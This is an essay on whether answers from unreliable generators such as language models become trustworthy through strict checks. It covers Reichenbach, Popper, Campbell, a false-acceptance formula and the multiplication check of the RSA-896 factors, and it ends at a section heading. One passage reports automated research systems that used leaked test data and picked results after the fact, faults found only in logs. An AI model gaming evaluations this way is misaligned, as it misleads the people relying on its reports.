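# Knowledge from unreliable generators paired with reliable checking

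## Finding an answer and having grounds to believe it

In a generate-and-test procedure, one part proposes candidate answers and another accepts or rejects them. Engineers, mathematicians and laboratory scientists have long worked this way, and much AI research now does too. A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) proposes proofs, computer programs, molecules or hypotheses. Many of them are wrong, and a test selects which to keep. This raises an old question in the theory of knowledge: if the source is unreliable, what entitles anyone to believe the result?

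A padlock with two number wheels has 100 possible codes, so a random guess is wrong 99 times in 100. Someone who guesses until the lock opens seems to know the code, and it would be odd to object that they found it by guessing. But their confidence depends on the assumption that only the right code opens the lock. A worn padlock may also open on a few wrong codes, in which case its opening is weaker evidence than it seems.

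The *generator* is whatever proposes candidates, such as a person, a random process or a language model. The *checker* is the procedure that accepts or rejects them, such as the lock in this example, a multiplication, a test suite or an experiment. The *specification* is the exact statement of what the checker tests, which may differ from what people want to know. A padlock tests whether the shackle comes free, but the guesser wants to know the code that the owner set. *Coverage* is the share of an answer's content that the check tests. If a friend of the owner confirms only the first digit, the check covers half of the answer and the other half is still a guess.

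### Discovery and justification

The usual terms for separating the origin of an idea from the grounds for it come from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who wanted to keep the theory of knowledge apart from psychology. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) observed that actual thinking is vague and skips steps that a complete argument would need. He left the study of thinking as it happens to psychologists and said philosophers should work on a "rational reconstruction", a version of the thinking with its logical links written out. He gave the example of a mathematician who finds a theorem in one way and presents it to the public in another. Reichenbach called the finding the *context of discovery*, and said that the published argument comes close to what he meant by the *context of justification*.

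Later writers mostly use the terms more loosely. On the most common reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, discovery means conceiving a theory and justification means assessing the support for it. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that Reichenbach meant something narrower in his 1938 book. Reichenbach's reconstruction had to keep any logical errors the scientist had made, and judging the argument was a separate job he called the critical task. His context of justification is therefore closer to a careful restatement of the argument than to an assessment of it.

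But Reichenbach often thought about testing. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, points out that he often wrote of "control" in the sense of the German *kontrollieren*, to check. One example is an engineer who sees a surprising rise of current in a vacuum tube, doubts it, checks the wires and batteries, and then swaps in a tube whose behaviour is already familiar.

Under this distinction, a disreputable origin doesn't count against an idea. The chemist August Kekulé said that the idea of benzene as a ring came to him from a dream of a snake swallowing its tail. Mizrahi (2025), in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, uses the story to argue that the dream neither supports the hypothesis nor gives a reason to dismiss it. Logic textbooks use the term "genetic fallacy" for treating a claim's origin as if it settled whether the claim is true. Mizrahi also reports a suggestion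 by the philosopher Ronald Giere that Reichenbach had a personal stake in the distinction, because if a proposer's characteristics have no bearing on the validity of a hypothesis, there are no grounds for sorting science into "Jewish" and "Aryan".

In practice, the distinction is less clear than the two names suggest. Schiemann, in *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts*, objects that origin and validity are two properties of every piece of knowledge, and that a researcher can ask about validity at any stage. This seems right, since a chemist may have six ideas in a morning and drop five after a quick calculation, alternating between guessing and testing many times before publishing anything. The objection does not remove the difference between asking how someone arrived at an answer and asking what supports it.

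Schiemann also quotes a 1951 remark in which Reichenbach denied that there are logical rules from which anyone could build a "discovery machine". Language models now do some of the work such a machine would have done, but they don't follow logical rules of discovery that anyone has written down, so the remark is more defensible than it might seem. Without such rules, the way a model arrives at a candidate doesn't guarantee that the candidate is correct, and the grounds for believing it have to come from testing it.

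### How much a passed test is worth

How good does the test have to be? Let *p*, the base rate, be the share of the generator's candidates that are correct before any check. Let *t*, the true-acceptance rate, be the probability that the checker accepts a correct candidate, and let *f*, the false-acceptance rate, be the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Out of *N* candidates, about *pN* are correct, and the checker accepts *ptN* of those. The remaining (1 − *p*)*N* are wrong, and the checker accepts (1 − *p*)*fN* of those. Dividing the correct acceptances by all acceptances gives the probability that an accepted candidate is correct:

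*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a generator is right once in 100 tries, a million candidates will include about 10,000 correct ones, and a checker with *t* = 0.95 will pass about 9,500 of them. If *f* is 0.05, the checker will also pass about 49,500 of the 990,000 wrong candidates, so the probability that an accepted candidate is correct is about 0.16. Roughly five in six accepted answers are then wrong, even though most people would call a test with a 5% error rate in both directions decent. If *f* is one in a million instead, about one wrong candidate passes alongside the 9,500 correct ones, and the probability rises to about 0.9999.

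| Base rate *p* | False-acceptance rate *f* | Probability that an accepted candidate is correct (*t* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.16 |

The generator's unreliability stops mattering only when *f* is small compared with *p*. An *f* of 0.05 is low enough for a generator that is right half the time, but far too high for one that is right once in 100. The true-acceptance rate, *t*, matters much less for belief. With *f* at one in a million, halving *t* leaves the probability that an accepted answer is correct above 0.999, though the checker rejects more correct answers.

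So the origin of an answer bears on whether to believe it, unless the check is very strict. Mizrahi allows that people should weigh an idea's origin as part of its justification when that origin is relevant to its truth, so doing this need not commit the genetic fallacy. The base rate is relevant in this way.

The value of *f* depends on the generator as well as the check. Casting out nines is an old check on arithmetic that compares remainders after division by nine. If wrong answers are off by random amounts, about one in nine passes, so *f* is about 0.11. With the same check, *f* rises to 1 for a clerk whose only mistake is to swap two digits of the answer, because swapping digits leaves the remainder unchanged.

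Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, build this dependence into a mathematical model of AI systems that generate candidates, verify them, store what passes and retrain on the store. Their false-acceptance rate is an average over the wrong candidates that the current generator produces, so it can change as the generator does. They describe a "contamination trap", in which correct answers that are also new become rarer as the system uses up the easy discoveries. The system then begins to store errors faster than discoveries, even at an *f* that did no harm at the start. In the table, with *f* fixed at 0.0005, reducing the share of new correct answers from one in 100 to one in 10,000 lowers the probability that an accepted answer is correct from 0.95 to 0.16.

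### Where the justification lies

Even when a candidate answer passes a strict check, philosophers disagree about what justifies believing it. The justification might come from the check alone, or from the reliability of the generator and check taken as one process.

The disagreement has a precedent in a dispute about computer proof. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. The program took more than a month to work through 1,834 cases, and no person could check all of its work by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that belief in the theorem depends on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true outputs. People can learn that only from experience, so in his view this piece of mathematics had become empirical.

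Tyler Burge disagreed, comparing reliance on a program to reliance on memory. A mathematician who recalls proving a lemma that morning relies on the proof she remembers, without first testing her memory and citing its success rate. Burge thought that a program deserves the same default trust if it carries out reasoning that its users understand and they have no reason to suspect a fault.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, side with Burge and apply his view to language models. They first consider a hypothetical neural network that has never misjudged whether a graph is four-colourable, and that approves all 1,834 cases. Because nobody can follow what the network does, its verdict gives only strong inductive grounds, like the word of a genius with a fine record whose explanations are unintelligible. But they argue that if a language model writes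 a proof in a formal language, and a separate program checks each inference just as a person would, then people know the theorem *a priori*, on grounds of reason alone, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. Their knowledge rests on the proof checker's output, not on how often the model is right.

Reliabilism instead holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Here the process is the generator and checker together, and the formula gives its success rate. In *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery*, Kelly describes Reichenbach as leaning toward this view about induction, with "reliabilist standards" for success.

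If the checker is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a wrong candidate, the dispute makes no practical difference. With *f* at zero, *p* drops out of the formula and every accepted answer is correct. With the same imperfect check, the probability that an accepted answer is correct can be 0.95 for one generator and 0.16 for another. A reliabilist can explain this difference, but someone who looks only at the check cannot. However, a reliabilist needs a value for *p* to say how reliable the process is, and one may not be available for a new kind of problem. Duede and Davey can at least point to a proof when someone challenges the belief. Their account fits formal proof well, but the reliabilist account seems the better guide for tests that let some errors through, as most tests outside mathematics do.

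### Opaque models on both sides of the line

Eamon Duede has also defended the use of opaque models in science more generally. He argues that opacity need not harm justification if researchers use the model only for discovery. One of his cases, which Duede and Davey retell, is a neural network that drew mathematicians' attention to a link between algebraic and geometric properties of knots. The mathematicians turned the link into a theorem and proved it. Their proof justifies the theorem, regardless of how the network works inside.

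Mizrahi argues that scientists should use black-box systems only in the context of discovery until those systems become explainable, because justification requires methods that other people can inspect. Mizrahi's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful even though it has no theory of how proteins fold.

Part of this argument goes too far. Mizrahi writes that nobody can test or confirm the outputs of a black box without knowing how it works, but then asks scientists to test those outputs by established methods. The defensible claim is that an opaque system cannot establish its own reliability. It might still serve as a check on something else if someone has measured its *t* and *f* on cases with known answers, which doesn't require knowing how it works. But as the clerk who swaps digits shows, rates measured on one kind of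 error may not hold for another. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) defends a related position, that people can trust a model they cannot explain as long as good reasons support its decisions. Duede holds that belief in the reliability of deep learning cannot be reduced to trust in instruments or to trust in experts, so neither kind of trust can simply be used as a model for it.

A more serious objection to both Duede and Mizrahi is that AI systems are no longer confined to discovery. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, describes agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, forming hypotheses and also designing the experiments. Mo admits that human reasoning is opaque too, but a human researcher has a reputation to lose, and colleagues can question or exclude someone who misleads them. None of this restrains an agent, so Mo wants automatic records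 of everything it does. Mo cites an evaluation of two automated research systems that found leaked test data and results picked after the fact. These faults are easy to miss in the finished paper, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to detect them.

Using a second model as the checker may not help much. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes systems in which some models generate hypotheses while others act as critics and methodologists. It recommends separating generation from acceptance, and warns that models with similar training may repeat the same errors. A critic that shares the generator's blind spots has a high *f* for the mistakes the generator makes.

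Duede could reply that who wrote a check is one more fact about origins. If an AI system writes a checking program and people can read and follow its code, the program's approvals are worth as much as those of Appel and Haken's program. If the check is another opaque model's opinion, then by Duede and Davey's own argument, it provides only inductive support. Mizrahi could answer that the restriction forbids putting an opaque system in charge of the tests. Mizrahi could still accept a test that an AI system wrote, as a discovered idea that people must justify by transparent means before they rely on it. Either way, someone has to verify the check, and whether that is practical depends on how much there is to read.

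Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, tried to keep that amount small. In their system, an AI agent writes a mathematical model of a scientific question, the assumptions it needs, and a proof in the formal language Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program, verifies every step of the proof, and a human reads only the assumptions and conclusions. The four tasks were simple, such as predicting when a cup of coffee at 90 °C will cool to 60 °C. Two agents worked on each task separately, and both reached correct answers with accepted proofs on all four. The human never had to read more than 97 lines, while the longest proof was 428 lines.

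Only proofs that had passed Lean's checks went to the human, yet in seven of the eight runs the human review took more than one round. Presumably the human sent some proofs back because their assumptions or conclusions were wrong for the problem, a fault Lean cannot detect. Eight runs on textbook problems are weak evidence about research, where nobody knows the expected answer in advance and choosing the assumptions may be most of the work. Duede and Davey leave open how far transparent checkers can deliver knowledge outside mathematics.

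## Popper, Campbell and the growth of knowledge by trial and selection

A proof checker can settle whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Most scientific theories make claims about cases nobody has observed, and no experiment can settle them in the same way. The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists make progress with such theories by guessing and then trying hard to show that the guess is wrong. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, found the same pattern of trial and selection in evolution, eyesight and everyday problem solving. Their work is a natural starting point for the idea that a good test can make up for an unreliable source of guesses, although Popper never thought that passing a test gives anyone a reason to believe a theory.

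### Popper's tests

Popper began with the problem of induction. However many white swans people have seen, it does not follow that all swans are white. Reichenbach thought that science needs a principle of induction to get from observations to theories, and that this principle shows theories to be probable rather than true. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper answered that the principle would itself need justification. Justifying it from experience would take another inductive principle, which would also need justification, and so on without end. Appealing to probability does not avoid the problem, because the rule that assigns the probabilities needs justification too.

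Popper's alternative starts with a guess. Like Reichenbach, he left the origin of ideas to psychologists, and he thought there was no logical method of having them. Once someone has proposed a theory, scientists deduce predictions from it with the help of other statements they already accept. They look especially for predictions that the current theory contradicts. If a prediction fails, it follows logically that at least one premise is false. If it succeeds, the theory may still be false, because false theories have many true consequences. Take the conjecture that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. It passes 40 tests in a row, from *n* = 0 to *n* = 39, and fails at *n* = 40, where the result is 41 × 41. Refutations in science are less final. Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, accepted that nobody can disprove a scientific theory beyond question, because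 observations themselves depend on theory.

The tests must be ones that a wrong theory would probably fail. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) traced this view to the years after the collapse of the Austrian Empire, when he was comparing Einstein's relativity with the theories of Marx and Freud. Einstein's theory implied that the Sun bends passing starlight by a definite amount, and the astronomers who measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919 could have found a different amount. Popper thought that admirers of Marx and Freud could explain any event after it had happened. Astrology had a huge number of observations, in horoscopes and biographies, but still fell short of scientific standards. When a wrong theory is as likely to pass a test as a right one, *f* equals *t*, and passing leaves the probability that the theory is right at *p*.

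Popper called a theory *corroborated* when it had survived severe tests, but he denied that the tests support believing it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he denied that successful predictions could establish a theory as true, or even as probable. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* he wrote that survival so far is "no reason whatever for supposing that it is actually true". Survival provides what he called a critical reason, a ground for preferring the theory to rivals that have done worse, until a better criticism or a better rival turns up. He thought nobody ever has a positive reason, a ground for holding a theory true. So Popper did not hold the view, which Duede and Davey defend for formal proofs, that the check supplies the justification.

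Popper held that scientific theories cannot have any positive probability in the mathematical sense. In the formula for accepted candidates, this sets *p* to zero, so the probability that an accepted theory is correct is also zero, however small *f* is, as long as some wrong theories can pass. His argument has little force for the code of a two-wheel padlock, where *p* is one in 100, because the claim concerns a single lock rather than an unlimited range of cases. But anyone who measures a checker's error rate on old cases and relies on it for new ones is using induction.

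The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that corroboration describes only a theory's past performance. An engineer who chooses a well-tested theory over an untested one expects it to keep working, but on Popper's account its past success is no reason to expect that. Popper could answer that it is rational to prefer the theory that has best withstood criticism, without predicting that it will keep working. That answer seems inadequate for people who have to rely on the engineer's bridge. Anyone who treats a passed test as a reason to believe a theory accepts some induction, as most scientists do, and follows Popper's advice about testing without accepting his view of what tests achieve.

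In his lectures at the London School of Economics, Popper described inquiry as a cycle that runs from a problem to tentative solutions, then to the elimination of errors by criticism and testing, and then to new problems (*Summary of Popper's lectures at the LSE*). He offered no recipe for finding the solutions. One of the twenty historical refutations he listed illustrates the cycle. Philipp Lenard's experiments on the electrons that light knocks out of metal conflicted with what physicists expected from Maxwell's theory of light. Einstein's proposal that light comes in separate quanta accounted for Lenard's results but raised a new problem, because light now seemed to be both a wave and a stream of particles. Popper insisted that refutations like Lenard's only created the need for a new theory, which somebody still had to think of.

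### Campbell's blind variation

Popper also compared new ideas to mutations, which arise inside the organism and which information from outside can only eliminate. *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (Campbell, 1997) reprints the core of a 1960 paper in which Campbell built a general theory on a similar comparison. A modern physicist knows vastly more about the world than some virus-like ancestor did, and nobody handed over that knowledge at any point in between. Each real gain went beyond what anyone could have deduced from earlier knowledge. Anyone who goes beyond what they know cannot tell in advance which direction is right, so the attempts that succeeded began as blindly as those that failed, and the environment they met made the difference.

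Such gains need three mechanisms: one that introduces variation, one that selects consistently, and one that preserves and reproduces whatever survives. In evolution these are mutation, survival and heredity. Someone guessing a padlock's code varies the guess by turning the wheels, tests it by pulling the shackle, and preserves the code that works by writing it down. Campbell later noted that variation and preservation work against each other, because a process can find something new only by copying imperfectly, but loses what it has found if it varies everything.

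In the 1960 paper, Campbell set three requirements for blind trials: they must not depend on the circumstances in which they occur, the correct trial must be no more likely at one point in the series than at another, and later trials must not use the direction of earlier errors. Trials can be blind in this sense without being random. A radar dish that sweeps the sky in a fixed order is blind because it would sweep the same way wherever the aeroplane was.

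The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2013) tries to make blindness a matter of degree in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*. He rates an idea from 0 to 1 on the probability that a person will generate it, its usefulness, and how far the person knows that usefulness beforehand. The product of the three measures how "sighted" the idea is. If a solver is 90% likely to try a perfectly useful idea, and her knowledge that it will work rates 0.9, the product is 0.81. If habit makes her just as likely to try it, but she has no knowledge of whether it will work, the product is zero, and her guess is blind even though it is right.

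Campbell claimed that blind variation and selective retention underlie every genuine increase in knowledge. According to Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett has defended a similarly sweeping view, that wherever adaptation improves, some process of generating and testing must ultimately be responsible. Bickhard and Campbell (2003) more cautiously wrote that variation and selection are in general the best explanation of fit.

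The cautious version is easier to defend. Cziko (1995), in *Without Miracles*, a book that mostly supports Campbell, gives the example of a locksmith who pushes a blank key into a lock and files it where the lock leaves marks. The marks guide the filing directly, so the locksmith doesn't have to make and reject a series of keys. Cziko replies that any such method that produces something new must itself have come from earlier trial and selection. This may be true, but it concerns the method's origin, and the method produces a working key whether or not Cziko is right about that.

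### Cheaper substitutes for trial and error

Groping in the dark is slow and sometimes fatal, so an animal that can replace it with a faster or safer search has an advantage. In 1974 Campbell arranged these replacements in a hierarchy, in which Cziko counts eleven levels. Cziko imagines a blind man who has to get out of an unfamiliar house. With only his hands, he must feel his way along the walls until he reaches a door, and he may fall down the stairs first. With a cane, he can make the same search with less risk of injury. An infrared device that turned distance into musical pitch would let him search the whole room from where he stood. Sight is a similar kind of search, since a hostage who slips off his blindfold still has to look around until he finds a way out.

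Thought lets a person test routes through the house without walking them. If he can see the room, he can imagine a route past the sofa, notice that a table blocks it, and imagine another. With a good memory, he can do this from a different room. He can also watch another guest open a door and find a cupboard, or the guest can tell him about it. Exit signs record what earlier generations learned about getting people out of buildings, and scientists who study evacuations can improve the signs. Other levels work more slowly. Evolution gave the man his hands, ears and instincts, and after a week in the house he walks to the door out of habit, without searching.

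Campbell called these substitutes *vicarious*. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference on systems theory, describes stored knowledge as a selector that anticipates the selection the environment would make. In effect, each substitute is a checker that takes less effort or risk than a direct trial and has its own false-acceptance rate. A closed glass door may look like an open way out, and the man discovers the mistake when he walks into it. A substitute is worth using only if it agrees with direct trials often enough, and only an occasional direct trial can show whether it does.

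Late in life, Campbell warned against using variation and selection as an argument for science, because they describe the spread of the Appalachian churches his relatives attended just as well as the spread of scientific theories. Languages also vary and spread, but Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal, and Romanian would serve just as well there. A belief may survive because it is true, because it flatters people, or because it holds a group together, so saying that it survived selection is uninformative unless we also say what did the selecting. Campbell thought evolution gives some reason to trust eyes, since animals whose eyes dangerously misled them would have died out. He saw no similar argument for trusting fellow scientists, whose honesty depends on fragile social arrangements.

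### Moving knowledge into the generator

The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon also described problem solving as generate-and-test. In their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, they used simple equations to show how the generator can improve. To solve 3*x* + 7 = *x* + 19 by plain generate-and-test, a program can try 0, 1, 2 and so on until both sides agree at 6. A better program moves the knowledge of what makes an answer correct, that the two sides are equal, from the tester into the generator. It subtracts *x* and 7 from both sides to get 2*x* = 12, and so finds *x* = 6 without generating any wrong candidates.

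Most problems don't allow a method this good, so for those Newell and Simon relied on *heuristics*, rules of thumb that usually help but can fail. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in elementary logic. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post, quotes Campbell's discussion of one of its heuristics. The program kept steps that made a formula more similar to its target and discarded steps that made it less similar. This greatly reduced the search, but it made the program miss proofs that begin with a step away from the goal.

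The post is part of a running argument about how much of such a search Campbell would call blind. On one reading, the heuristic itself counts as blind because it might be wrong. According to the post, Campbell thought the heuristic applied something already known, and only the search through the remaining options was blind. This seems right. If every fallible rule were blind, almost all human thinking would be, and the word would no longer distinguish anything. Campbell also wanted to credit the heuristic and the search separately. The heuristic explains why the program skipped a million useless steps, but not how it found the right one among those that were left.

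### Guided guesses and large spaces

Critics doubt that scientists guess blindly. Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, note that an astronomer's new conjecture is nearly always about asteroids rather than steroids. Their first answer is that people overestimate how much guidance there was because they don't see the failures. They borrow an example from Dennett, in which a swindler writes to a list of gamblers, telling half of them that a team will win and the other half that it will lose. The next week he writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and divides them again. If he starts with 1,024 gamblers, then after five weeks 32 of them have seen five correct predictions and may well believe he can see the future.

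Stein and Lipton admit that hidden failures cannot be the whole explanation, because nobody could reach something as intricate as Kepler's laws by unseen random guessing. Their second answer is that heuristics do guide scientists, but most of them survive from earlier blind trials. They compare these heuristics to a half-formed wing, which couldn't lift an animal off the ground but may have helped it trap insects. This is a plausible account of how the guidance arose, but it matters much less to someone deciding whether to trust a particular guess today. That person needs to know how often guesses guided in this way turn out to be right.

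Campbell agreed that most hypotheses are wise. Cziko quotes his reply that restraints on a search, wise or stupid, "do not explain novel solutions". A mechanic working on a car that won't start knows not to inspect the muffler, but if her experience doesn't favour the battery, the starter or the fuel pump, she has to try them in some order. On this view, knowledge guides a solver until it runs out, and the remaining trials are blind. It is hard to think of evidence that would count against this, though, because any further guidance a critic finds can be treated as more knowledge. Cziko concedes that the theory can become true by definition when its supporters state it this way.

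Another objection is that blind search takes too long. Cziko gives the example of a thief with a stolen bank card, who may have to try all 10,000 four-digit numbers because a wrong number gives no clue to the right one. If a faulty machine beeped at each correct digit, the thief could find the number one digit at a time, in at most 40 keystrokes. For a 20-digit number, the beeps would cut the maximum from a hundred billion billion attempts to 200 keystrokes. Blind variation becomes practical in large spaces when the test gives credit for partial success, because the searcher can then keep the best attempts, vary them and test again. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search this way, using a language model to propose changes to programs that have scored well.

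Partial credit can also mislead. Cziko's example is a drug for high blood pressure that helps a little at a low dose, hardly at all at a middle dose, and most at a high dose. A doctor who raises the dose in small steps, and goes back whenever the results get worse, will settle on the low dose. Reaching the high dose takes a blind jump past the middle one. So the objection about large spaces still holds for problems where a near miss looks no better than any other failure. On those problems, the generator needs real knowledge or a lot of luck.

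Gabora (2013) thinks the theory misdescribes creative work even when the search succeeds. Gabora's example is Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch changed the standard by which he judged the next, so the sketches never competed on the same terms. Since Campbell required consistent selection, this is a strong objection for much of art, and for early research in which people are still deciding what would count as an answer. The objection is weaker once someone has fixed the specification, as a mathematician does by stating a theorem before looking for a proof.

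### Support from where a theory came from

Campbell credited selection with producing fit, and Popper thought the origin of an idea irrelevant to its standing, but some earlier philosophers thought origins mattered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Laudan distinguished in 1980 between generative and consequentialist theories of scientific method. On a generative view, a theory deserves trust because someone reached it from the evidence in the right way. Francis Bacon, for example, told investigators to tabulate where a property is present and where it is absent, and to use the tables to find its cause. On a consequentialist view, a theory deserves trust when its consequences agree with observation, however it was reached. Laudan argued that philosophers gave up on a logic of discovery once consequentialism had prevailed, because the way a theory was reached no longer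 counted towards its justification.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers throughout the eighteenth century were already testing consequences, and the earlier believers in method did not expect it to give them absolute certainty.

Thomas Nickles, another philosopher of science, argued in the 1980s that the way a claim is generated can still justify it. Scientists support a claim both by reasoning from it to predictions and by reasoning to it from what they already know. The inverse-square law of gravity can be supported either way. According to Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's orbital period *T* is proportional to the cube of its distance *r* from the Sun. A planet on a circular orbit accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²*r*/*T*². Putting *r*³ in place of *T*² shows that the acceleration is proportional to 1/*r*², which rules out every other power of the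 distance at once. Guessing the inverse-square law and then predicting Kepler's law from it is a good test of the guess, but doesn't show that every other guess would fail.

Nickles's point holds even if someone first thought of the law in another way and derived it afterwards, so it doesn't depend on the psychology that Popper and Reichenbach wanted to leave out. But the derived law is only as secure as the premises, which here include circular orbits and the accuracy of Kepler's law. And theories that introduce entirely new kinds of things seldom follow from what people already know.

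A way of reaching a result can support it without being a derivation, if it leads to the truth often enough. The base rate *p* measures this support. A strict consequentialist ignores the support, which is safe when the checker is sound.

### Whether a trained generator is blind

A language model has learned from an enormous record of earlier human trials, including many of their failures. Its training is not blind in Campbell's sense, because it changes the numbers inside the model in whatever direction reduces the error, and Campbell's definition excludes using the direction of earlier errors. Cziko classed this kind of learning in the much smaller neural networks of the 1990s as instruction rather than selection. Cziko compared instruction to copying a program onto a second computer, which gains an ability although nobody has discovered anything new.

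When a model proposes a standard textbook proof, its proposal is about as sighted as a proposal can be. On an open problem, its training still excludes most of the nonsense. Among the remaining candidates, the model is blind to the extent that it is no more likely to propose a correct one than a wrong one. Once people have solved such problems, they can measure this blindness by checking whether the model's higher-ranked candidates were correct more often than its lower-ranked ones.

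But a generator can be far from blind and still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose a problem has a trillion possible answers, only one of them correct. Training narrows these to a shortlist of 1,000, which includes the correct answer nine times in ten. A candidate drawn at random from the shortlist is correct with probability 0.0009. That is 900 million times the probability for a random draw from all trillion answers, but it is still far too low to justify believing the candidate.

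The narrowing matters a great deal once there is a test. With *t* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.0005, a shortlisted candidate that passes has a probability of about 0.63 of being correct, compared with about two in a billion for a random draw that passes the same test. The whole difference comes from the generator, as Nickles would expect.

In the remaining one case in ten, the correct answer is not on the shortlist. Proposing more candidates from the shortlist then doesn't help, and any candidate the checker accepts is wrong. The Logic Theorist had this weakness with roundabout proofs. Cziko warns that a restriction that once helped may later mislead, as the assumption that everything revolves around the Earth did in astronomy. A model trained on a scientific literature can pick up assumptions common in that literature, and if one of them is false, the model may fail to propose a right answer that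 conflicts with it.

Confidence in an untested proposal should therefore roughly match the model's success rate on similar problems, counting its failures. Someone who has seen only the published successes will overestimate that rate, like the swindler's last 32 gamblers.

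## Checking the factors of RSA-896 by multiplication

Anyone can check a claimed pair of factors without knowing how reliable their source is. In September 2026, two engineers working with AI agents broke the public record for factoring large numbers, one after the other. Anyone with a computer could confirm each result with a single multiplication.

RSA, an encryption method from 1977, relies on the fact that two large primes are easy to multiply but seem very hard to recover from their product. A user publishes the product as part of a public key, and anyone who factors it can read the user's messages. In 1991, RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. MathWorld (2005) lists a $75,000 prize for RSA-896. The contest ended long ago, but people still use the numbers to measure progress in factoring. Some are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their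 length in bits, so RSA-260 has 260 digits (862 bits) and RSA-896 has 896 bits (270 digits).

### Two records in sixteen days

The previous record was RSA-250, which has 829 bits. According to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), factoring it took tens of thousands of machines a few months, or about 2,700 years on a single processor core.

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". He said he had used "good old paper and pencil". *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, an early news report in Scientific American, explained that readers could confirm the claim by division. It also suggested that Lu had tried primes at random, apparently without AI. That cannot be right, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits. So for several days people knew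 that the factor was correct, even though published accounts of how Lu found it were wrong.

Lu described the method on 9 September. He used the general number field sieve, the standard algorithm for numbers of this size, in a heavily optimised version of the open-source program CADO-NFS. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak summary of his account by kjfriedo, credits Cognition's Devin coding agents with helping to write and speed up code for GPUs (chips that do many calculations at once), tune the settings and organise the runs. The computation took two weeks and about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000.

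Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 on 19 September. Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). A Japanese summary, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), adds that Claude managed the computation as low-priority jobs on up to 2,048 GPUs when regular work left them free. In November Lu factored RSA-270, which at 895 bits is one bit short of Weis's record (*Is RSA broken?*, 2026, a monitoring site).

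Factoring 1649 by a simpler relative of the number field sieve illustrates what the computing was for. The square of 41 is 1681, which is 32 more than 1649, and the square of 43 is 1849, which is 200 more. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6400, or 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1649, and their difference is a multiple of 1649. Since 41 × 43 = 1763, that difference equals (1763 − 80) × (1763 + 80), or 1683 × 1843. The greatest common divisor of 1683 and 1649 is 17, and dividing 1649 by 17 gives 97.

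The sieve's counterparts to useful remainders like 32 and 200, which factor into small primes, are called relations. For RSA-260, the sieving stage took 3,813 GPU-days and produced 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct. Finding relations whose product is a square took another 467 GPU-days of linear algebra on a matrix of about 656 million rows. Choosing the polynomials that set up the search took most of the remaining computing time.

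A bug in the agents' code could have corrupted the relations and wasted the whole run, but it couldn't have made two wrong numbers multiply to RSA-260.

### Comparing the effort

To check the factors of 1649, we multiply 17 by 97. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and both of its 135-digit factors, which end in 919 and 489. Multiplying those endings gives 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. Many wrong pairs would pass this quick test, so a proper check needs all the digits. By hand, that takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a patient person could finish in a few days. A laptop can do it in about a millionth of a second. Finding the factors took thirty GPU-years, or nearly a billion seconds. That is about a million billion times as long as the laptop needs to check them, even before allowing for how much more a GPU does per second.

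Multiplication is a sound check, so the base rate drops out of the acceptance formula and the number of earlier failed attempts doesn't matter. The specification has to exclude 1 × *N*, which multiplies to *N* but is useless, and the person checking has to copy *N* from the challenge list rather than from the person claiming success. A faulty chip could also get the multiplication wrong, but anyone worried about that can repeat it on another machine with different software.

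Multiplication also doesn't show that the factors are prime, which takes a separate test. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), an entry in an online database of primes, lists the larger factor of RSA-260 as prime. If RSA Security made *N* by multiplying two primes, the only other pair of factors is 1 and *N*, but we have only the company's word that it did.

### Certificates and the class NP

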